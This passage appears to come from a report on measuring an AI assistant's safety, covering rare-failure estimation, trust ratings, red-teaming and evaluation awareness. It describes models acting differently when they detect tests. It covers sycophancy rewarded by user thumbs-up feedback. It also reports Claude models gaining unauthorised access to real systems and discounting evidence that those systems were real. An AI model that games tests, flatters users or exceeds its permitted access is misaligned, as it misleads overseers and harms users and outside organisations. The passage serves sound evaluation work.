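### What prior evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which combines an observer's prior beliefs with the test results. An observer with no prior knowledge who sees a system run for some time without failing should give it a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. For the bank, 50,000 conversations are only about 18 hours of traffic. If the sample were its only evidence, the bank should expect a 50% chance of a severe violation in the next 18 hours. The chance of a month without one would be 50,000 ÷ 2,050,000, or about 2.4%.

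Prior evidence can improve these odds. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, the probability of t further conversations without a severe violation is

(b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of clean conversations observed and b is the strength of the prior belief. In effect, b is a number of clean conversations that the observer credits to the system before the test begins. To reach even a 50:50 chance of a clean month, the bank needs b + t₀ to equal 2 million. The sample supplies 50,000, so prior belief has to supply the other 1.95 million, or 97.5% of the total. A critic should therefore spend more time on the reasons for the bank's prior belief than on its sample.

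One possible reason is a good record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini show that if n earlier projects all succeeded, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). If five earlier versions of the assistant met the bank's standard, the sixth would have a six in seven chance of meeting it too. This assumes that the new version is similar enough to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity between software products. The assumption would be especially doubtful if the bank had replaced the underlying AI model. Even a long record can mislead, as it did with US telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

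The bank could also argue from the system's structure. Suppose the assistant tries to reveal a stranger's balance in one conversation in 100,000, and a separate filter misses one such attempt in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one leak in 10 million conversations, or one every five months. But this assumes that the assistant and the filter fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which programs written by separate teams for the same task failed together more often than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. If the filter misses half of the attempts the assistant actually makes, the bank will have ten leaks a month.

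Mathematical proof can provide stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that combining a good development record with a long failure-free test justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

### Making rare failures common enough to count

Butler and Finelli's testers could see only whether a program had failed. A language model, however, assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Testers who have access to these probabilities, as they often do, can calculate how likely the model was to write any given reply.

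A model can answer the same question safely thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues sent five models 313 harmful requests without using jailbreaks. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the team drew 10,000 answers to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Drawing so many answers takes a lot of computation. Importance sampling needs fewer because it draws them from a deliberately weakened copy of the model and then corrects for the weakening. Suppose the bank's assistant has a one-in-100,000 chance of revealing a balance in reply to a particular trick, and a weakened copy has a one-in-ten chance. A thousand replies from the copy would contain about 100 leaks. If the copy is 10,000 times as likely as the original to write each of them, each counts as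 one ten-thousandth of a leak. The total is 0.01 leaks in 1,000 replies, which matches the original's rate of one in 100,000. In practice, each reply has its own weight, much as each item did in Pinterest's sampling.

To estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers, Angell and colleagues add a pattern to its internal activity that makes such answers more likely. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and any mistakes by the AI judge that decides which answers are harmful will affect the estimates. The team tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

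In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's weights to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one type of event with a probability below one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. But they used small models, and their estimates for such rare events could be wrong by a factor of about 16.

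They call the main danger of importance sampling under-coverage, which means that a weakened copy may fail in different ways from the original. For example, the bank's copy might state balances outright, while the real assistant leaks them by confirming a stranger's guess. The sample would then contain few or no leaks of the second kind, and the estimate would probably be far too low.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

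Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, uses safety training to find a way to weaken the model. In their main example, they trained Qwen3-8B to write code that compares passwords in the same amount of time whatever the input. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the password. The models from before and after training typically don't fail at all in 2,000 attempts each, so a test this small can't show whether the training helped.

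ALE has three steps:

1. **Amplify.** ALE compares the token probabilities of the two models to find what the training changed. It then reverses the change and pushes further in the same direction, past the original model, until failures become common.
2. **Locate.** It scans different strengths of this reversal without judging any answers. The aim is to find a strength at which failures are frequent but the logarithm of their rate still rises in a roughly straight line.
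3. **Estimate.** It draws 1,024 answers at that strength and judges them. The share of failures gives one point on the line, and the token probabilities of the failed answers give its slope. Extending the line back gives the failure rates of both real models.

In the password example, 124 of the 1,024 answers failed. In 37 of 41 test cases, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the rate that Reichherzer and colleagues measured directly. The rarest failures occurred a few times in 100,000 attempts, and measuring rates that low directly can take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

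The method did worse when the model had to write whole functions, which can fail in several ways. One estimate was about eight times too low and another five times too high. Importance sampling on the same answers did better when the amplified model reproduced the real model's failures, but much worse when it didn't, with one estimate 77 times too low. Testers can't know in advance whether the amplified model will reproduce those failures, because finding out requires the direct measurement that the method is meant to replace.

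ALE also needs the token probabilities of both models, and it works only if the training changed how often the failure occurs. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it on one model family, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code. Their results are good evidence that developers can measure some very low failure rates, but not yet that they can do so for long conversations with customers.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

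Importance sampling and ALE estimate how often a model fails on given prompts. An operator also needs to know whether customers will send worse prompts than the ones it tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts this from the tested prompts that came closest to causing a failure.

The method first measures each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. It then fits a line relating the ten highest values to the number of prompts, and extends that line to larger numbers. Suppose the bank finds that the worst of every 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a leak, and the worst of every 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. These chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the pattern holds, the worst of 10,000 prompts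 would cause a leak about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test and deployment sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same instructions.

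The predictions covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as had been tested, and they were based on the assumption that later prompts would come from the same source. An attacker who adapts to the assistant would break that assumption.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses when the forecasts go wrong. Under typical conditions they tend to be too high, which is the safer error, but they can be much too low if the test prompts happen to miss a rare and dangerous type. In one illustration, a small model had to keep a password secret, and the ordinary test prompts included none of the specially optimised attacks that would appear later. The forecast success rate for the worst prompt at extracting the password was about 35%, but the real rate was about 93%.

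A bank that rents its model usually can't see its weights or all of its token probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. The researchers used it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. But the method generates artificial prompts, and they caution that the results do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. The bank could use the results to compare two models before renting one, or ask the developer to run one of the other methods on prompts from the bank's own traffic.

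Such an estimate could support a much stronger claim than clean conversations can. Suppose fraudsters try to extract a balance 2,000 times a month, and the developer estimates that one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. The bank should then expect 0.02 leaks a month, or about one every four years. To support that rate with the rule of three, it would need 300 million clean conversations, or more than 12 years of traffic. If the developer's estimate were three times too low, the bank would still expect only about one leak every 17 months. But if fraudsters found a wording that the developer had not tested and that worked once in 100 attempts, the bank could have 20 leaks a month.

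## What user trust ratings can show

The bank also quotes an average trust rating of 4.6 out of 5. This rating comes from customers and doesn't depend on the bank's own rules or grader, so it could reveal problems that the violation rate misses. But the bank is using a measure of how some customers feel to support a claim about how the assistant behaves.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is users' attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself, roughly that it is competent, honest and reliable enough to deserve trust. But Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, note that the literature uses "trustworthiness" both for an objective attribute of the trusted party and for other people's perception of it.

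User trust and ethical behaviour can each occur without the other. A customer who gets a clear, friendly loan recommendation with one fee missing will probably trust the assistant, because nothing in the chat reveals the fee. A customer may be annoyed and give the assistant one star when it interrupts a payment with a correct warning about a scam. Ratings are therefore better evidence about things users can observe, such as rudeness, than about things they would need an expert to check. The bank's main rule concerns whether a list of loan costs is complete, which few customers can judge.

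### How researchers measure trust

The easiest method is to ask a single question, such as "How much do you trust this assistant?" Customers may think it refers to the security of the app, the accuracy of the answers or the bank's reputation, and the average rating mixes all three.

A validated scale is a set of questions that researchers have tested to check that they measure the intended attitude. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, for example, separates performance trust (belief in a system's capability) from moral trust (belief in its integrity). A customer might think the assistant is good at arithmetic but pushes loans too hard, and only a scale that measures the two kinds of trust separately would show this. Validation makes a scale a better measure of trust, but it doesn't show that the system deserves that trust.

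Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons tie a user's rating to a particular conversation. Sharma and colleagues used these ratings to study conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had followed Claude's advice and acted against their own values, which they often seemed to regret. Users can mark down a harm they have noticed, but someone who has just accepted a false belief doesn't know it is false. The evidence is observational, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful replies.

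Researchers can also observe reliance, meaning whether people follow the system's advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of chatbots used for information search, measured general trust in chatbots with a four-question scale. It also recorded whether participants chose the chatbot's answer and, separately, whether that answer was correct. The separation matters because a high rate of reliance is as ambiguous as a high trust rating if some of the advice is wrong.

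### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how positive user signals led it to release a bad update. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

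Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and these suggested that people liked the update. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the update because of the positive figures, despite the testers' impressions.

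After two days of monitoring early use, OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined to cause the problem. One change added a reward signal, a score that training pushes a model to raise, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the days after the release, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI also used thumbs data to help judge the A/B test, so the test partly measured something the model had already been trained to improve.

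These accounts of the failure are credible because OpenAI had little reason to invent its own mistake. They are weaker evidence about its causes, because OpenAI published neither the ratings nor a comparison with the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases in response to qualitative warnings, even when A/B tests look good.

### Experiments with flattering AI

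Controlled experiments can show more clearly whether flattery raises trust while making people's judgement worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot. The table compares those who got flattery with those who got criticism.

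| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with replies in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat of eight turns | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the first and third experiments, they also reported 6% to 8% more performance trust and 6% to 9% more moral trust, and were 13% more inclined to return. They didn't seem to recognise the flattery as bias, since they rated both kinds of AI equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). When participants believed a reply came from an AI rather than a person, they trusted it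 less, but it influenced them just as much.

The imagined conflicts are better evidence of poor judgement than the live chats, because outsiders had already agreed who was at fault. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so it is unclear how much of the gap in trust came from people liking flattery rather than disliking criticism.

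*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later set of five studies that did include a neutral chatbot. In one, 1,364 people either had no chatbot or discussed personal topics with a flattering, neutral or challenging one every other day for three weeks. Users of the flattering chatbot felt better understood than users of the neutral one and found the conversations more helpful, but they ended up less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, but a survey at the end of a chat would have missed it. In another of the studies, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred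 the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice.

Trust can also change while the system stays the same. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to the same flattering chatbot about real conflicts, and some of them saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and performance trust by 0.11. It had no statistically significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests, because the estimated fall in how right people felt was 0.08 standard deviations, not much smaller than the fall in performance trust, and the data are compatible with a fall of up to 0.19. Still, an operator could shift its trust ratings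 by adding a banner, without changing any of the chatbot's replies.

Users can trust a more accurate AI system less. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was correct in the end 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default version and 8.7% for a very flattering one. Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They rated their trust in the accuracy-first version at 3.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.26 for the default. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful, although it had been told to be respectful. The very flattering version's ratings did not differ significantly from the default's. Because accuracy and ratings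 came from different tasks, the experiment doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. It also can't show whether people disliked being disagreed with or disliked how the model expressed its disagreement.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the main counter-evidence. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest or to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and then either chatted with an AI or decided without one. Of the considerations the default chatbot raised, 62% favoured the user's initial leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together when they chatted than when they didn't, and those who chatted were more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had expected the chats to push people further apart.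 Users also rated a more flattering version of the chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable.

These results are compatible if people rate a system lower for contradicting them but don't keep rating it higher as it flatters them more. The setting probably matters too, since an investment decision threatens someone's self-image less than a quarrel with a friend does. The bank's rating could fall if its assistant became more willing to tell customers that they can't afford a loan, even if they were better off as a result.

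### Harms too rare to move an average

Ratings also change little when a safety improvement matters only in rare conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries, which are short notes that carry warning signs from a user's earlier conversations into later ones. The summaries made replies safer in OpenAI's hard tests, but in everyday chats the company found no meaningful user preference between replies with and without them.

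OpenAI offered this as evidence that the feature doesn't spoil ordinary conversations. That is a reasonable use of the finding, although OpenAI gave no sample size or margin of error. But the finding also implies that everyday ratings would stay about the same if OpenAI removed the feature.

The bank's average rating has the same weakness. The bank's clean sample was compatible with up to 120 severe violations a month among 2 million conversations. If the customers in all 120 conversations gave one star instead of five, the average over all conversations would fall by only 0.00024 stars. At a 3% response rate, only about four of those customers would answer the survey.

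### What the bank's 4.6 leaves out

If the bank surveyed all 500,000 of the assistant's monthly users, the 3% who replied would be 15,000 people. With that many replies, the usual margin of error is only about 0.01 points. But that margin covers chance differences between random samples, and doesn't account for customers choosing whether to reply.

Without any assumption about the other 97%, the bank can only calculate limits. If all of them would have given one star, the average over all users would be

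0.03 × 4.6 + 0.97 × 1 ≈ 1.1

If all of them would have given five stars, it would be

0.03 × 4.6 + 0.97 × 5 ≈ 5.0

Neither extreme is likely, but the true average could plausibly be much lower than 4.6. Suppose half of the customers would give five stars and half would give three, for a true average of 4.0. If 4.8% of the five-star group reply but only 1.2% of the three-star group do, the overall response rate is 3% and the average reply is exactly 4.6. The true average could also be higher than the reported one if angry customers were more likely to reply.

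The bank would learn far more by picking 1,000 customers at random and contacting them repeatedly by phone, post and email than it can from the 15,000 replies it has. Collecting more replies of the same kind would not help. If 600 of the 1,000 answered with an average of 4.6, the average for the whole group would be between about 3.2 and 4.8, whatever the other 400 thought.

Even a perfect survey of current users leaves out people who have stopped using the assistant. Suppose 100,000 of the 500,000 customers would rate it 2 and the rest 4.6, for an average of about 4.1. If those 100,000 leave, the average rises to 4.6 even though the assistant hasn't improved. To avoid this, the bank should survey everyone who used the assistant in, say, January, including those who had stopped by June.

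Even that survey would miss affected people who never used the assistant, such as the mother whose son gets it to move her savings into his own account. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 51% of US adults did not use chatbots in February 2026. Users can still ask chatbots for advice about these people, or act on that advice at their expense.

### What users notice that a rulebook misses

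Defenders of ratings can argue that the bank's rules and grader also miss problems, and that often only customers can notice them. Users know when an assistant has talked down to them, misunderstood their accent in a voice message, offered a credit card for the third time after they said no, or told them to phone the branch when they are deaf. Each of these replies could pass every rule the bank has written. On questions of respect and pressure, the user's experience is also part of what the bank is trying to measure, so an expert who disagreed with most users would need a good reason.

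The GPT-4o episode partly supports this view. User feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days after the release, and OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Low ratings are therefore often more informative than high ones. A low rating can be unfair, as when a customer marks down a bank's assistant for correctly refusing an overdraft, but the bank can check by reading the conversation.

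The bank gets more from ratings by looking for clusters of low scores than by publishing the average. Suppose 300 of its 15,000 replies came from Polish speakers, who averaged 3.1, while everyone else averaged 4.63. The overall average would still be 4.6. The bank could use the low score to decide which conversations to read first, perhaps before anyone had thought of a rule to check, but the score would not prove that the assistant treats Polish speakers badly.

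### Asking about specific experiences

People can recognise a particular behaviour even when their answers to a general question don't reveal it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) has people rate separate features of a chatbot's manner, such as uncritical agreement and obsequiousness. In one experiment, its scores for highly flattering and less flattering chatbots differed by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large gap. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated flattering and critical AI as equally objective. The two studies used different chatbots, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the bank should ask about concrete events.

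For example, the bank could ask its random sample of 1,000 customers whether, in the past month, the assistant had

- kept suggesting a product after they declined it
- left them unable to finish a task because of their language or a disability
- made them feel foolish for asking a question
- told them something about a cost that later proved wrong.

Reports of bad experiences are also easier to interpret when many people don't reply. If 18 of the 600 who answer say the assistant kept pushing a product, then at least 1.8% of the 1,000 people surveyed had that experience, provided the 18 remember correctly. The 400 who didn't answer could only raise that figure. Among 500,000 customers, 1.8% would be about 9,000 people, before allowing for sampling error.

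Some questions should be asked later, because a borrower may give five stars after the chat and discover the undisclosed fee only when the first statement arrives. The bank could ask the same customer again three months later and compare the two answers. It should also follow a random sample of complaints through to the end, reading the original conversations and recording whether the customer lost money and got it back. For every complaint it upholds, it can check whether the grader had flagged the conversation. If the grader missed most of them, the bank's measured violation rate is probably too low.

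### Testing whether reliance is warranted

Users' reliance on a system is warranted if they follow it when it is right and not when it is wrong. To measure this, the bank needs tasks with known answers, such as choosing the cheaper of two loans. Volunteers would answer, see the assistant's advice, and answer again. The bank would count how often they accepted correct advice and how often they accepted incorrect advice. It would include only cases where the assistant disagreed with their first answer, because otherwise a volunteer who already knew the answer would seem to be relying on the assistant.

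Suppose the bank tests two versions of its assistant in this way, each in 1,000 cases of disagreement. Each version's advice is right in 800 cases and wrong in 200. Version B sounds warmer and more certain than version A.

| Result | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Volunteers followed correct advice | 720 of 800 (90%) | 776 of 800 (97%) |
| Volunteers followed wrong advice | 60 of 200 (30%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
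| Volunteers followed advice overall | 78% | 94% |

Version B scores higher on trust and overall reliance. It leads to 56 more correct decisions than version A when the advice is right, but 100 more mistakes when it is wrong. If each mistake costs a borrower about as much as each correct decision saves, version A is the better assistant. Version A's users also tell good advice from bad much more often, perhaps because it shows its calculation or indicates when its answer is uncertain.

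The bank could add a group that decides without an assistant, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, to find out whether the advice improves decisions. The volunteers should use invented money, and the bank should tell them afterwards which advice was wrong. The method works only for questions with a correct answer, so it can show whether customers are right to rely on the assistant's loan comparisons, but not whether they should follow its advice on lending money to a brother.

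## Whether red-teaming and release tests predict behaviour in use

Production records and user ratings provide little evidence about rare or hostile situations, so a robustness claim depends heavily on red-teaming and other tests before release. The results are useful to customers only if the system behaves the same way in use, and there are good reasons to doubt that it always does.

### Planning a red-teaming exercise

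Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a red team should settle three things in advance: what counts as a success, which goals the attackers pursue, and the conditions they work under. The conditions include the attackers' resources and information. The bank's plan might look like this:

| Part | The bank's plan |
|---|---|
| Goals | 100 things the assistant must not do, such as revealing a stranger's balance |
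| Attackers | Four security specialists, two complaints handlers and an AI model that writes further attempts |
| Information | Whatever a customer can see in the app, but not the assistant's internal instructions |
| Budget | Ten attempts at each goal, over two weeks |
| Success rule for balances | The assistant states or confirms any figure from an account that the tester does not hold |

Each choice affects what the team can find. The complaints handlers know how ordinary customers get misled, which a security specialist may never have seen. Attackers who had read the assistant's instructions would probably succeed more often, and the bank would learn more from their results about a dishonest employee than about a stranger. If the success rule left out the word "confirms", the team would miss leaks where the assistant agreed with a correct guess.

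### Proof that a failure exists

If one tester gets the assistant to reveal the balance of a dummy account, the bank can no longer say that its assistant never reveals a stranger's balance, however many clean conversations it has on record. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". Red-teaming can also find kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for, which the bank can then add to its rules and its grader's instructions.

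The bank can't infer from this discovery how often balances leak in production traffic. At one success per 1,000 attempts, it should expect a leak about every ten months if fraudsters make 100 attempts a month, and ten leaks a month if they make 10,000. The exercise doesn't measure how many attempts fraudsters make, and its success rate applies in production only if real fraudsters are about as skilled and persistent as the testers.

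An exercise that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds something. If all 1,000 of the bank's attempts had been independent and had failed, the rule of three would put the success rate of similar attempts below 0.3%. At 2,000 attempts a month, that would still allow about six leaks. The result would set no upper limit on the success rate of approaches the team didn't try.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

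Operators often want a number from red-teaming so they can say a new version is safer than the old one or a competitor's. Chouldechova and colleagues show that such comparisons often fail, even when the counts are correct. One reason is that the term "attack success rate" is misleading. It usually means the share of goals that attackers achieved, which rises when they make more attempts at each goal.

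If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98, or 98%

In a published comparison of two attack methods on the same model, one scored 89% and the other 31%. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 replies to each harmful request and judged the most promising one. For the second, they generated and judged only one reply. The first method may be better, but the scores don't show that because they were produced differently. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

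They also tested how much repetition alone can achieve. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests from another study, without disguising them, and drew 50 replies to each. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The original study had reported 31% for single replies to the same requests, and 88% for the most successful of the 17 attack methods it tested. The two teams used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the attackers' apparent skill may have come from the number of tries.

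The choice of requests also affects the attack success rate, because helpful answers to harmless requests can be counted as successful attacks. Many of the 160 supposedly harmful requests were harmless, such as a question about how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly not break it in two, and be borderline in seven.

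Graders can create a difference between two systems where none exists. In one of the paper's examples, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of the replies from each. Yet it reports a success rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if the grader has a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system's replies, but 90% and 30% on the second's:

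- first system: 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46%
- second system: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

Graders make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders often mistook a safe style of reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

The bank could get very different figures for the same version of its assistant. Suppose 40 of its 100 goals are impossible to achieve, any attempt at one of another 50 has a 1% chance of success, and any attempt at one of the last ten has a 20% chance.

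| Design of the exercise | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt per goal, perfect grader | 2.5% |
| Ten attempts per goal | 14% |
| 100 attempts per goal | 42% |
| One attempt per goal, without the 40 impossible goals | 4.2% |
| One attempt per goal, grader with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate | 7.1% |

If the bank tested version 4.1 with 100 attempts per goal and version 4.2 with ten, it could report that successful attacks had fallen by two thirds even if both versions were equally easy to attack. To compare them fairly, it should use the same goals, attackers, information and budget for both, and check the grader separately on each version's replies. It should also hide some goals from its engineers, because they might otherwise block only the attacks they know about. Finally, it should keep a detailed record of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published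 studies often define their success rates ambiguously, and nobody can recalculate a rate on a different basis without such records.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness can distort the results of even a well-designed test. Suppose the bank's assistant breaks a rule in 1% of conversations that it takes to be real, but in only 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 95% of the bank's tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the two violation rates are

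- in tests: 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 0.15%
- in production traffic: 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 0.96%

The tests would understate the real rate by a factor of more than six, and running more of them wouldn't help. Tests could also overstate the rate, because a model may behave worse if it concludes that nothing it does in a simulation has consequences. The tests would be accurate in this respect if the assistant suspected a test as often in use as in testing, or if its suspicions didn't affect its behaviour.

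Current models are good at recognising tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records from tests from 333 records of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The real records came from public sources, so scores might differ on an operator's private traffic. A model that can recognise a test when asked also may not consider whether it is being tested otherwise.

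A model may detect a test without mentioning it in its replies. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six models with publicly available weights. In every model, the activity of at least one layer distinguished test prompts from real conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to a set of test prompts contained no sign that the model had noticed a test. The internal signal also barely helped predict which prompts would lead a model to mention testing. The test prompts differed from the real ones in subject and style, so the internal signal may partly reflect those differences.

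In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to behave differently in tests. The models added type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often when a task looked like a test. After the researchers removed every detected mention of testing from the main model's reasoning, a gap of 7.0% in its use of type hints remained. In a smaller model, the gap was 65.3%. The result shows that a difference in behaviour can persist even when the reasoning contains no detected mention of testing. It does not show how common such differences are, because the researchers trained the models to behave this way.

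There is also evidence that awareness of being tested affects more important behaviour than the use of type hints. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), models refused 63.3% of the time when their reasoning mentioned a possible test, but only 36.3% of the time when it didn't. This is a correlation, and blatantly dangerous requests may both look like tests and prompt refusals. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested the effect of awareness more directly. It measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then added a note to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models. An openly announced test would therefore have made these models look more impartial than they normally are.

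The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from the safety documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed some of the model's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, it less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved more. At least some of its good behaviour in those tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising that the situation was artificial.

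Some evaluators already withhold a verdict when a model shows awareness of being tested. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned the testing too often for the results to be reliable.

The bank can make its tests harder to recognise by using realistic names, account histories and spelling mistakes instead of a customer called Test User with exactly £1,000. It can then show a model a mix of tests and real conversations, as Li and colleagues did, and check whether the model can tell them apart. If the model can, the bank should be wary of using the violation rate from those tests to predict the rate in use.

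### Anthropic's assessment of real incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the partner's test environment left them connected. As is usual in such exercises, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

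These incidents reverse the usual worry about evaluation awareness, because the danger was that a model would mistake a real situation for a test and cause real harm. Anthropic at first reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

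Anthropic replayed parts of the record of the most serious incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, the model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

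Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within its permitted scope. In simulations of the situation that Anthropic has since built, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

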